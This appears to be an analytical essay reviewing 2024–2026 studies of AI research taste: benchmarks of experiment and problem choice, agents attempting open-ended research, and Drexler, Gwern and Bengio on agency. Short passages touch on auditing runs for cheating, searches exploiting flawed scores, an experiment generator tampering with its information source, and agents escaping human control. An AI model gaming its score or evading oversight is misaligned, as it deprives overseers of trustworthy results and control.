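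The small scale of TasteVal's experiments is another reason for caution. Each experiment fits on one chip, and scoring usually takes less than ten minutes. A model could do very well on TasteVal without being able to predict which of its improvements would still work in a model thousands of times larger. Jaffe and Sherburn found that the ranking of models hardly changed when they counted only the first 10 hours of each run, which is reassuring about run length but is little evidence about scale.

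OpenAI reports more uneven progress in its own research. By October 2026, its agents completed an estimated 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. They succeeded in 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 35% of those that involved launching them. These figures measure coding and operations as well as taste, so they don't contradict TasteVal. They suggest that a lab still needs people to help carry out a model's good experimental ideas to get the full benefit of them.

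The human baseline also relies on only two or three experts per task, so one unusually good or bad performance could change a task's result considerably. Exame adds that the experts may not represent the most experienced researchers. They also had to get used to the format. The monitor rejected an average of 5.6 of their experiments per run, mostly for being underspecified, and rejections became 69% less frequent between the first and last 10 hours of computing. Rejected experiments used no computing time, so they were mainly an annoyance. The ban on AI help probably matters more, because researchers now routinely use AI. TasteVal compares AI with unaided experts, and an expert who could consult Opus 5.5 might beat both.

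Other features of the study probably make the models look worse than they are. Jaffe and Sherburn made little effort to optimize the models' set-up and let them spend far less than the experts' budget.

No outside group appears to have repeated the test, which is hard to do because the tasks are private. Keeping them private protects the results from contamination, but it also prevents outsiders from judging how representative the tasks are or whether they suit some models better than others. Claude models coded the experiments, checked the messages and audited the runs for cheating, and four of the five best results came from Claude models. This may be a coincidence, and running the same tasks with a Coder from another company would help to check. Kokotajlo and Lifland, whose forecasts draw on the results, also supported the design of the evaluation.

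Other measurements point broadly the same way. In METR's update *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) conclude that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. A replication would need new tasks of the same kind, preferably with larger models, slower feedback and more experts per task.

It would still leave out problem choice, so it could not test the assumption that problem choice improves as fast as experimental taste. The recalculated AI Futures forecast depends on that assumption.

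## Can AI systems choose which problems are worth working on?

The goals in TasteVal were already set, and there is no score for choosing a goal. A lab that spends six months on one problem never learns what it would have gained from another, and the value of its choice may take years to become clear. Tests of problem choice therefore depend on human judgment, such as reviewers' ratings, experts' preferences or the papers a field later publishes.

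### Ideas before and after someone tries them

Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024), in *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, asked 49 natural language processing researchers to write a project proposal each, and had a language model write proposals on the same topics. A group of 79 researchers reviewed the proposals without knowing who or what had written them, and rated the model's ideas as more novel, at 5.6 out of 10 compared with 4.8 for the human ideas.

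In *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (2025), the same three authors tested whether the ideas worked. They recruited 43 researchers, randomly assigned each a human or AI idea, and had them carry it out and write a short paper. After execution, reviewers' ratings fell more for the AI ideas than for the human ideas on novelty, excitement, effectiveness and overall quality. The AI ideas lost their lead, and on many measures the human ideas scored slightly higher.

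Both studies used a 2024 model, and 43 projects are too few to show which kind of idea was better in the end. The organisers also set the topics, so neither study tested the choice of a topic. But the fall in ratings shows that experienced reviewers can overrate untried proposals, which is a problem for later tests of problem choice because most of them rely on opinions about such proposals.

### Agreeing with experienced researchers

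In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested whether models prefer the same proposals as experienced researchers in AI safety, the study of how to prevent harm from AI systems. They began with 93 proposals that researchers had written for a four-month fellowship. Claude Opus 4.6 inferred questions that might have motivated these proposals, then wrote 135 new proposals in answer to 45 questions. Ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience scored the new proposals from 1 to 5, with four people scoring each proposal. They then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

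Before the discussions, researchers agreed on which of two proposals was better only 53% of the time, barely more often than chance. Agreement reached 68% for judgments that researchers still held with strong confidence after discussion. For the final test, Baig and colleagues kept only the 92 pairs that a strongly confident researcher had scored at least two points apart. They estimate that other researchers would agree with the preferred choice on 77% of these pairs.

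The best of the 19 models, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers on 60% of the pairs. Almost all the others scored within the range expected from guessing. On 92 pairs, a guesser's score has a standard deviation of about 5 points, so the best of 19 independent guessers would also score about 60% on average. Fable 5's result may not be luck, since its score rose from 48% at its lowest reasoning setting to 60% at its highest. It was the only model that improved with more reasoning in both versions of the test.

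A model with perfect judgment would still score below 100%, because the researchers sometimes make mistakes. If each researcher independently picks the better proposal with probability *q*, two of them agree with probability *q*² + (1 − *q*)². Agreement of 77% then implies a *q* of about 0.87, so the model would score about 87%.

The models made some of their mistakes because they often focused on how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it. They had the same instructions as the researchers, which said not to focus on this. Fable 5 scored 69% on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. If that figure and the 60% come from the same runs, it was right on only about a quarter of the other 18 pairs, where both proposals answered the same question. Hiding the question raised the models' accuracy on those 18 pairs by 17 points. A lab could probably fix this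 kind of error more easily than a lack of judgment.

The recorded discussions also show why researchers disagree. In 23% of cases, they had different expectations about facts, such as how well a technique would carry over to new situations. In 21%, they gave different weight to importance, novelty and the chance of success. In 17%, one researcher had misread the proposal. A predictor of experimental results could help with disagreements about facts, but it could not determine how much weight to give importance.

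The test has several weaknesses. The 92 pairs reuse only 50 proposals, and each correct answer is one person's opinion. One model wrote all of the proposals, so the test doesn't show whether models can recognise an outstanding human idea. The 77% also applies only to the clearest pairs. On ordinary pairs, the researchers hardly agreed, so a model could not have predicted their choices much better than chance.

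In political economy, *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) found even less agreement about which questions matter. Hall and Myers had 19 models propose studies of American politics. PhD candidates and AI graders compared these proposals with condensed versions of well-known papers by the political economist James Snyder, without knowing which was which. Both groups gave separate judgments of how convincingly each study would answer its question and how much the answer would teach. GPT-4's designs beat Snyder's only 9% of the time, but designs from almost all frontier models released since January 2026 usually beat them. Most models still chose less valuable questions than Snyder did.

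The human graders did not consistently agree on which questions were good, though they could still prefer Snyder's on average. Hall and Myers suggest that question quality may not be a meaningful concept in their field. If so, models have no clear target to learn from. AI research partly avoids this problem because some questions eventually prove worth asking when they lead to better models.

### Predicting what a field will do next

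Another way to test models is to compare their proposals with what researchers chose to do. In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents the research literature up to the end of 2025 and asked them to propose new projects in four areas: machine-learning systems, code generation, world models (which predict how an environment will change) and automated research. The team compared more than 90,000 proposals from six models with the papers researchers published in those areas between January and August 2026.

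They measured similarity in two ways. For citations, they divided the number of references two documents shared by the total number of distinct references across the two, and looked for each document's closest match. For ideas, a language model summarised each document's problem, motivation, approach, research plan and type of contribution, and another model judged which of these matched.

The 2026 papers don't closely resemble one another either, so Zhong and colleagues used the similarity among those papers as the human level. In the area of machine-learning systems, the human level for citations is 0.21, which is roughly what two papers with 30 references each would score if they shared ten. The models' proposals scored between 0.03 and 0.05, equivalent to two or three shared references. Across all four areas, the proposals reached about 26% of the human level on citations and 18% on ideas.

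The 18% mostly reflects approaches and plans, because the score gives more weight to rarer kinds of agreement. If a fraction *p* of human papers match another paper on a given part of the idea, that part gets a weight of −log₂ *p*. Among human papers on machine-learning systems, 28% matched another on the problem but only 4% on the approach, so agreement on the approach counts about 2.5 times as much. Approach and plan together make up nearly three-quarters of the total weight.

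Zhong and colleagues conclude that models are better at finding a field's directions than at turning them into concrete approaches. The evidence that models can find directions is weaker than this suggests, because much of the variety in their proposals came from topics the researchers assigned. In one comparison, the researchers had DeepSeek-V4-Flash agents write as many proposals on automated research as there were human papers. The papers covered 200 kinds of task, while the proposals covered 36 when the agents chose their own topics. The proposals covered 125 when the researchers assigned topics in proportion to the existing literature, and 192 when the agents could also read one another's proposals.

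The proposals also rarely addressed the same specific problems as the papers. On this measure, DeepSeek's proposals reached 4% to 18% of the human level, depending on the area and the method. Llama 4 Scout, an older model, usually did better but never reached half the human level.

Some of this gap has causes other than taste. Researchers writing in August 2026 had read papers and used models released after the agents' literature ended, and one team may publish several related papers in a year. The populations were also smaller, with 300 proposals each in the main test, although populations up to 17 times larger still fell well short. A more important limitation is that most of the models were small or inexpensive, such as Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, so the results are weak evidence about what Fable 5 or GPT-6 Astra would propose.

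### Good taste or conformity?

A model that perfectly reproduced a field's choices would propose only what researchers were already about to do. A lab often gains more from a good problem that everyone else has overlooked, but *IdeaTaste*'s matching score would count such a proposal as a miss. Researchers' shared expectations can also be wrong. In Anthropic's April study, agents succeeded in many directions that the researchers had expected to fail.

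Zhong and colleagues tried to find out whether unusual proposals were overlooked opportunities or just weak ideas. They gave 11 reviewers 96 proposals and 96 papers from 2026 without saying which were which. Half of each group had a match in the other group and half did not. The table shows the average scores out of 100:

| Document | Overall rating | Expected success |
|---|---|---|
| Human papers with a matching proposal | 50.0 | 69.0 |
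| Human papers without one | 49.0 | 72.4 |
| AI proposals with a matching paper | 39.2 | 54.2 |
| AI proposals without one | 37.9 | 46.6 |

Reviewers expected the unusual AI proposals to succeed less often, which is some evidence that the field had good reasons not to pursue them. But reviewers gave those proposals almost the same overall rating as the others. Human papers without a match did about as well as those with one, so originality was not a disadvantage in itself.

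Of the six models, Llama 4 Scout matched the most human ideas, but reviewers gave its proposals the lowest average rating, 22.5. It may have matched many papers by proposing obvious ideas.

The reviewers' scores may be biased too. The reviewers identified 86% of the AI proposals as AI-generated and may have marked them down for it, though they also suspected 39% of the human papers. Reviewers from the same field may share its blind spots. The human papers also had an advantage, because before publishing, their authors had probably dropped many ideas that didn't work.

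Agreement with human choices is therefore better evidence that a model can predict what researchers in a field consider sensible than that it has good taste. Such a model could still help screen proposals when researchers are short of time. *TASTE* has the same limitation. When Baig and colleagues gave models examples of researchers' preferences, the models often just looked for the techniques that particular researchers liked. Someone would have to carry out a model's unusual choices to find out whether they are better than the field's usual ones.

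### Two open questions and six days

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, had agents carry out entire projects on the main research questions of two unpublished NeurIPS submissions. One question was how to describe and control the personas that language models adopt. The other was how to detect when a model that makes predictions from tables receives data unlike the data it had before. The submissions' authors wrote the questions without hinting at their own solutions, and later graded the agents' papers as conference reviewers would. Kirgis and colleagues call this a shadow evaluation because the agent works on the same question as the original researchers without seeing their work.

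An agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days for each question, $3,000 to spend on AI use, and additional computing resources for experiments. It had to decide which hypotheses to pursue, what evidence would settle them and when to try something else, but it did not choose the question.

The authors rejected both papers, giving the one on personas 2 out of 6 and the other 1. The agents had done all the engineering, including hundreds of experiments, with only minor help. Their first hypotheses were reasonable too, and resembled the authors' own early ideas. Most of the failures came later:

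- **They gave up on good ideas too early.** On the question about tables, the agent tried six approaches and rejected all of them within 14 hours, mostly on the basis of small or artificial datasets. It had more than 100 hours left, but it never tried a new approach.
- **They stopped exploring too soon.** The agent working on personas had planned 42 hours of exploration. It settled on a method after five.
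- **They drew conclusions that were too broad.** After a few detection methods failed, one agent argued that no such method could work.
- **They answered criticism with caveats.** An AI reviewer built into the set-up never recommended accepting either paper, but the agents kept qualifying their claims instead of rethinking the project.
- **They left resources unused.** Both spent less than half of their budget for AI use.

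The early rejections were especially harmful because the agents tried their most ambitious ideas first. If a small experiment has a 30% chance of detecting a real effect, an agent that relies on it will discard a correct hypothesis 70% of the time and move on to a less interesting one. David Africa, one of the graders, noticed that one agent's hypotheses "grew narrower and less interesting as it discarded each one". So an agent can start with good problems and end up working on poor ones because it misjudges the evidence.

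The AI reviewers noticed many of the faults that the human graders later raised, but listed them alongside trivial ones. This suggests that a lab might be able to train agents to respond better to criticism. But it is hard to know how good the AI reviewers were, because they judged only bad papers, and a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as reliable.

Kirgis and colleagues repeated the project on tables with GPT-5.6 Sol and different agent software, and saw many of the same failures. This agent did find a real dataset to work with, but it spent its entire $3,000 in just over two days.

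Two rejections are weak evidence about how often agents fail. An agent that could answer half of such questions would still fail both a quarter of the time. Before the experiment, 12 of the study's co-authors gave a median estimate of 30% for the chance of a paper good enough to earn at least a weak acceptance. At that rate, two independent attempts would both fail about half the time. The logs are more informative than the number of rejections because they show the same mistakes in several runs.

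The graders knew an AI had written the papers, and they had spent months on their own answers, so they may have been harsh on a different approach. The agents also had to produce a paper even if they found nothing worth reporting. No human researchers attempted the questions in six days with the same resources, and many might also have failed to produce a NeurIPS paper. The study didn't include Opus 5 or Fable 5, which may do better.

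Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) say in *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, an essay on the results, that they are known for their position in the debate about self-improving AI, and that this could have influenced the study. They published the reviews and sought out collaborators with different views. Some think the agents lacked creativity, while others think the agents became locked into their early beliefs. Kapoor and Narayanan expect agents to speed up work with a clear score, such as making models more efficient, but they don't think this will lead to explosive progress. They accept that nobody yet knows how much AI progress depends on open-ended research.

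### Who sets the direction at AI companies

Anthropic has tested whether its models can detect when a project is going wrong. It found 129 moments in real research sessions when a researcher had taken an unproductive detour, showed models the work up to that point, and asked them for the next step. Another Claude model, given the outcome of each session, compared the suggestions with what the researcher did. It rated Claude Opus 4.5's suggestion as better 51% of the time, and that of Claude Mythos Preview, tested in April 2026, as better 64% of the time.

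Anthropic chose moments when people had made poor decisions, so these figures don't show that the models have better judgment than its researchers. The improvement between models is more informative, because both were tested on the same moments. But the test covers steps within a project that a person had already chosen. Anthropic describes choosing which problems matter as a human advantage, at least for now.

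At OpenAI, where people still set the research priorities, high-level planning made up a minimal share of the text that coding agents produced in both January and August 2026. This measure could miss a large change, because a decision that commits a team to six months of work may take one sentence, while the code for it takes thousands of lines. OpenAI also reports that people had to intervene at least once in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that its agents completed successfully.

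Anthropic's best-known figure, announced in September 2026, is that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, Ghaffary's Bloomberg report on the announcement, describes this work as "driven by" Claude. Under Anthropic's definition, "leads" doesn't mean that Claude decides what to work on, though both descriptions could suggest that it does.

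The figure uses a scale from Epoch AI that runs from AL0, with no AI involvement, to AL5, with no human involvement. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that at AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close human direction, and at AL4, which Anthropic calls "leads", it completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. AI would identify the problem itself only at AL5, and Anthropic found no area of its research where Claude had reached that level. A person who asks Claude to find out why a training run is unstable has already chosen the problem, even if Claude does the rest.

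Anthropic based the 26% on internal records such as Slack messages and used its own models to rate the work. The company acknowledges the risk of using AI to evaluate AI-generated work, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*. A model might give too much credit to an agent that wrote a long report and miss a conversation in which two researchers decided what the agent should do. The method could still show a real trend if its errors stayed constant, and a rise from under 1% to 26% is too large to come from small rating errors. However, the trend shows how much of a task people delegate, not who chooses the task.

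A company could test more directly how well its models choose problems by collecting project proposals from its researchers and its models, hiding who wrote them, and funding a random sample from each group. If 10% of the researchers' projects succeeded and 20% of the models' did, the company would have to fund about 200 from each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. That might be affordable for projects that take an agent a day, but not for those that take a team six months.

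## Does good taste require breadth, agency or only skill?

An AI system can be general in three ways that matter for choosing research. It can know about many subjects, it can be free to set its own problems and measures of success, and it can act over many steps, using each result to decide what to do next. Existing systems combine these features differently:

| System | Broad knowledge | Sets problems and measures | Acts over many steps |
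|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest-neighbour predictor built on experiment records | No | No | No |
| The evolutionary search that found the Lion optimizer | No | No | Yes, by a fixed procedure |
| Language model that ranks proposed experiments | Yes | No | No |
| Karpathy's autoresearch | Yes | No | Yes |
| General AI researcher | Yes | Yes | Yes |

If good taste needs only one of these features, or none, a lab could get it from something much less than a general AI researcher.

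### Broad knowledge

Researchers sometimes choose an experiment because it resembles something that worked in another field. Diffusion models, which generate images, grew out of ideas from statistical physics, and a system that had read only AI papers would have been unlikely to make the connection. Broad knowledge also helps a researcher judge what a result is worth. If a change makes training 5% cheaper but each answer 10% more expensive, it saves money on a model that a lab will use in a few experiments but loses money on a product with millions of customers. A system that had seen only training records could not tell the two cases apart.

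On the other hand, AI research is a single field, and labs record their experiments in unusual detail. Researchers rarely import ideas from physics, and once they have imported one, a system that learns from the records can build on it. Researchers also produce less highly cited work when they change fields, which suggests that much of taste is knowledge of a particular field. A person can write the value of each result into the score, so the system can choose experiments without being given the reasons a result matters.

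Even if breadth is necessary, a lab can have it without a general researcher. Drexler's report *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) argues that a system can know a lot about the world and still be limited to a narrow task. For example, a translation program does better if it understands what a text is about, but translation is still its only task.

Tests of today's models can't show whether breadth is necessary, because nearly all the systems that choose experiments well began as general language models. The models that know more about biology and law also reason better and were trained with more compute and on more AI papers, so comparing GPT-4 with Claude Opus 5.5 can't isolate the effect of breadth.

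The lack of a strong narrow system is weak evidence too, because labs have little reason to build one. *Updating Drexler's CAIS model*, a later critique, says that Drexler's report neglected foundation models, the general models that developers adapt to many tasks. The report gave the impression that developers would train a separate model from scratch for each task. A lab that already has a foundation model can usually adapt it at a much lower cost than training a specialized model, so it never learns how good the specialized model would have been.

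A lab could find out by training three models of the same size, with the same compute and the same collection of AI papers, code and experiment records:

- **The broad model** also reads ordinary text on every subject.
- **The narrow model** gets enough simple English to read a proposal, and otherwise spends its training on more passes through the AI material.
- **The control model** gets the same simple English, plus logic puzzles and games that exercise reasoning without teaching it about other fields.

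All three models would then rank the same untried experiments. If the narrow model did as well as the broad one, breadth would be unnecessary for this part of taste. If the control matched the broad model and both beat the narrow one, the broad model would have gained mainly reasoning skill from the ordinary text. Knowledge of other fields would matter only if the broad model beat both others.

The lab would need about 960 pairs to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a model that is right on 70% of pairs from one that is right on 64%, or fewer if the models tended to make the same mistakes. Some pairs should come from areas missing from the records, where simple predictors have done worst. The main difficulty is that the narrow model might run out of useful AI text before it became good enough for the comparison to be informative about frontier models.

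### Freedom to change the question

Suppose a researcher working on the data-selection task discovers that the Zulu test text comes mostly from Bible translations. A good researcher would change the test, but a system that only minimizes the score would select as much Zulu scripture as it could find. Results often show that a measure is bad or a question is confused, and a system that must keep both fixed can't act on such results.

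But fixing the test is different from deciding that Zulu matters. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the score from models, the models built their own tests for a goal someone else had set. A lab could likewise let an AI system replace a faulty proxy score while people decide what the score should measure. In Drexler's account of automated research, AI systems can devise new performance metrics while people increasingly concentrate on describing tasks and evaluating results.

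How much freedom the system needs depends on how long its score stays reliable. Suppose a score works for about 10,000 attempts before the search finds a serious flaw in it. A lab that makes 100 attempts a day needs a new score about every three months, which a person can easily supply. A lab that makes 10,000 attempts a day needs one every day. Faster search can therefore turn replacing the score from an occasional human task into a constant one, even if the purpose of the research never changes.

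Letting the searching system fix its own score is risky because it could choose a measure that makes its existing results look good. A separate system could check the measures instead. Drexler notes that independent systems can review and test one another's work, as competing teams of engineers do. So premise 3 is right that a narrow optimizer can't fix its own score, but a lab can have another system with an equally limited job fix it.

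### Learning by choosing what to test

In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016), the pseudonymous writer Gwern argues that agent AIs, which act by themselves, will become more intelligent than tool AIs, which only make predictions or suggestions for people to act on. Agents have a commercial advantage because customers want the work done for them. The argument relevant to taste is that agents also learn better, because they can choose what to learn from.

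A system learns little from most data because it can already predict what the data will show. Suppose training becomes unstable above a certain learning rate and a lab wants to find the limit. Ten runs at evenly spaced rates, all chosen in advance, narrow the possible range to 1/11 of its original width. If each run tests the midpoint of the remaining range, ten runs narrow it to 1/1,024. Gwern cites the general result for a simple problem, where using earlier results to choose each example reduces the number needed to reach an error of *ε* from roughly 1/*ε* to roughly log(1/*ε*).

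Acting can also reveal what is missing from the records. AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go program, reached professional level by learning to predict human moves, and became superhuman by playing against itself and exploring positions absent from human games. Experts' records have large gaps because experts avoid obvious mistakes, so they never record what happens after one. Gwern adds that an agent can always choose not to act, so with enough data it should do at least as well as a tool.

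These examples make a good case for choosing each experiment based on the results of the last, but a weaker case that doing so requires a general researcher. The midpoint rule is a few lines of code, and a narrow optimizer could handle many of Gwern's other examples, such as choosing training images or tuning a learning rate.

The system that chooses the experiments doesn't have to run them either. If a person takes each result to a question-answering model and asks what to test next, ten runs still narrow the range to 1/1,024 of its original size, and the lab loses only the time the person takes.

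Go is also unusually easy to explore. A computer can play a game quickly and the rules always determine a winner, so AlphaGo could learn from a huge number of games. No lab can afford millions of large training runs. Gwern acknowledges that agents are harder to build, may need much more compute to train, and can need either more or less data. The argument that an agent never does worse than a tool depends on the agent having already learned when acting helps, which also takes data.

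### A separate service for each research task

Drexler accepts that AI could automate AI research almost completely, but denies that this requires a general agent. He writes that agents in automated research are "useful products, not necessary components". A lab would use specialised systems, which he calls services, for each step. In the data-selection task, one service could propose filters for web pages, another forecast their effects, a third run the training and a fourth check whether an improvement was larger than the noise. People would set the objective and evaluate the results.

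His example of engineering design shows how such services would produce new ideas. One part of the system turns a conversation with the user into a technical specification. The core then repeatedly generates, simulates and scores candidate designs, and stores useful ones in a library that later projects can search. Developers, helped by other AI systems, upgrade the services with experience pooled from many uses. AI research as a whole keeps accelerating without any single system improving itself.

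Something still has to coordinate the services. After a failed run, it must decide whether to try a different filter, question the forecast or look for a bug. A coordinator that made these decisions for weeks in pursuit of one goal would fit the usual definition of an agent. Drexler says that a complete set of services would include coordination, and that the set would be as general as the artificial general intelligence others expect from a single agent. By his argument, a lab doesn't need a single general researcher, but it still needs general ability somewhere.

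Dividing the work may also lose information, if the service that runs experiments reports a final score but leaves out anything odd that happened during the run. There is little evidence on how much this matters, though in TasteVal one model did about as well directing a separate Coder as writing the code itself.

With foundation models, different services can now be separate calls to the same language model. One call can propose filters and another can check for noise, each with different instructions and records. Drexler reviewed his report four years later in *Reframing Superintelligence LLMs 4 years* and concluded that its abstract model still fitted reality quite well, although language models had developed very differently from anything he had anticipated.

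### A scientist that doesn't act

The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and his collaborators have proposed a system with broad knowledge and no agency, mainly because they think general agents could escape human control. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, call it Scientist AI. One part of it generates theories that explain the data, and the other estimates the probability of answers to questions. They describe how it would take part in research:

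1. The system assigns probabilities to competing theories, based on the existing data.
2. It proposes experiments that are likely to reduce the uncertainty between them.
3. People run the experiments or simulate them.
4. The results join the data, and the cycle starts again.

Nobody can compute the expected information gain of every possible experiment, so Bengio and colleagues would train a separate generator to propose informative ones. The system would keep no memory between questions, and two identical questions would get the same answer. They say it would become an agent if its answers and new observations went straight into its next question.

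*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) is stricter about how the system may learn. In its design, training rewards the predictor only for explaining a fixed set of data, never for what happens after people use its predictions. Data about those consequences can be used only as part of a larger dataset in a later training run. Separate software that people can inspect would do any planning, and the paper's safety argument doesn't extend to agents built this way.

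Gwern's argument implies that these restrictions would slow learning. Finding the unstable learning rate takes ten tests in a row, and retraining a large model after each one would be absurd. A person could include the latest results in the next question, but the more this was automated, the more the arrangement would resemble the agent that the design is meant to avoid. Even an experiment generator needs safeguards, because it might propose tampering with the source of the information it looks for. Bengio and colleagues suggest excluding such tampering from the experiments it can consider.

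The proposal also leaves people to choose the problems, and it is unknown whether a Scientist AI would have good experimental taste. The 2025 paper is a research plan, and the 2026 paper is a theoretical argument that specifies some essential parts only by what they must achieve. In the ranking tests, Claude Opus 5 forecast results without running anything, which is better evidence that a system can help choose experiments without acting. The tests cover only part of the job, because people had already proposed the experiments.

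### Taste as a stock that loses value

*You can't skip exploration* treats research taste as a kind of capital, which researchers build up through experience and which loses value as the field moves on, especially quickly in AI. A simple equation captures the idea:

d*K*/d*t* = *gX* − *δK*

The stock of taste, *K*, gains *g* from each experiment and loses value at a rate *δ*. With *X* experiments per year, it settles where gains and losses balance, at *K* = *gX*/*δ*. If AI makes the field move five times as fast with only twice as many experiments, and taste also goes out of date five times as fast, the stock eventually falls to 40% of its old level unless each experiment adds 2.5 times as much taste. Progress that comes from choosing experiments better, without running more of them, could therefore reduce the taste researchers need to choose well.

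Regular retraining may be enough to keep taste up to date, without an AI researcher that works continuously and learns as it goes. If taste loses half its value in six months, a model that a lab retrains every month will have, on average, about 6% less taste than a model that is always up to date. If research goes ten times faster and the half-life falls to 18 days, the average loss from monthly retraining rises to about 41%. The lab would have to retrain every three days to bring it back to 6%.

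A lab can also give a model recent records to read when choosing experiments. In Wang and colleagues' tests, records made Claude Opus 5 considerably better at ranking experiments, without retraining or an agent that remembered earlier projects. On this account, taste requires fresh information, which a database can supply. Drexler makes the related point that digital systems in general, unlike people, can keep learning separate from performing each task.

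But the records may leave out too much. *You can't skip exploration* notes that people usually learn more from doing research than from reading about it, because a written account contains only a small part of the experience. An AI system's logs could include far more than a human researcher writes down, including every abandoned run and every forecast the system made beforehand. If a model trained on such logs still chose worse than the agent that produced them, that would be good evidence that taste needs a continuing agent. No published test appears to have made this comparison.

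### Are coding and taste the same skill?

Kwa's suggestion that coding and taste belong to a single range of skills is plausible because both involve testing guesses. A programmer looking for a bug guesses at a cause, picks a quick test that could rule it out and revises the guess. A researcher planning a six-month project does much the same with slower and more expensive tests. If Kwa is right, AI systems will take over larger research decisions as they get better at long tasks, with no clear point at which they acquire taste.

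The main reason for doubt is that choosing research projects brings less feedback than coding does, and the feedback is less reliable. A coding agent can check thousands of guesses in a day, and the program either runs or crashes. Someone who chooses research projects gets perhaps a few dozen results in a career, and luck affects all of them. A training method that depends on plentiful, reliable feedback may work well for small tasks but stop working at some point as tasks get larger. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested could do all the engineering for a research paper but dropped promising hypotheses after weak tests, as one would expect if an agent can be good at engineering without being good at choosing what to pursue.

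Comparing today's models won't settle this either, since better general models tend to improve at both. A more useful test would be to train a model only on harder coding tasks and measure whether its choice of experiments improved. A large improvement would support the single range. It would also mean that earlier systems had lacked skill at longer tasks, not breadth or freedom to choose problems.

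### What human choice costs in speed

A lab can have people choose while narrow tools search, or it can give both jobs to an AI researcher. Keeping people slows the lab more when they have more results to judge and when work is held up longer for their decisions.

Suppose one person can judge 20 results a day, and one result in 20 is important. If the lab's tools produce 20 results a day, the person reads them all and finds the important one. If the tools produce 200 a day, ten will be important, but a person who reads 20 at random still finds only one on average, and 180 results go unread each day.

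A filter recovers much of the loss. If the quality of results and the filter's estimates both follow bell curves, a filter that ranks 77% of pairs correctly would put about six of the ten important results among the 20 that the person reads, and one that ranks 64.4% correctly would put three or four there. An AI researcher that judged all 200 results as well as the person would find all ten important ones, but one that recognised only half of them would find five, fewer than the person with the better filter.

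Waiting is a separate cost, and it matters when each experiment depends on the last. Suppose the person works from nine to five and needs half an hour to judge a result and choose the next experiment, while an AI researcher does this almost instantly at any hour. Ignoring weekends, they would get through this many experiments in a day:

| Length of each experiment | With a person choosing | With an AI researcher choosing | Advantage of the AI researcher |
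|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 13 | 288 | 22 times |
| 2 hours | 4 | 12 | 3 times |
| 24 hours | Just under 1 | 1 | Almost none |

Waiting for a person to choose the next experiment slows research most when experiments are short. Automatic search also works best on short experiments, so a lab can often let a narrow optimizer run hundreds of them and have a person review the best results. When training runs take days, the wait for a person hardly matters. Avoiding that wait with an AI researcher helps most when experiments take an hour or two and each result needs careful interpretation.

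Planning ahead helps only a little. A person who leaves at five could write instructions for the night, but there is time to run eight two-hour experiments in a row before nine the next morning. If each had two possible results, a complete plan would have to cover 255 situations, compared with seven for a plan of three experiments.

Drexler thinks people can stay in charge without such delays. He distinguishes taking part in the research loop, which can slow it down, from guiding and monitoring it. People can set objectives, evaluate the resulting methods and watch for danger while the loop keeps running. For larger strategic decisions, he expects AI systems to offer a short list of excellent options, from which someone in a hurry could choose almost immediately. In this arrangement, people hand over the choice of individual experiments, though not necessarily to a general AI researcher.

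Gwern expects people to lose even their remaining role, because slow human decisions limit the pace of the whole process and a competitor that removes people from it gains a large advantage. People may also start to make the decisions worse. In "advanced chess", where people play with computer help, grandmasters at first chose most moves themselves. Later players mostly picked from the computer's suggestions, and by around 2007 human mistakes increasingly decided games.

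Chess players could see this happening because every game had a winner. A lab choosing between research directions might keep people involved in those choices too long, or remove them too early, without noticing. It could check by letting the AI system overrule people on a random tenth of decisions about which experiment to run next, then comparing the progress that followed those decisions with the progress that followed the rest. This check would be harder for decisions about which problems to work on, because they produce few comparable results.
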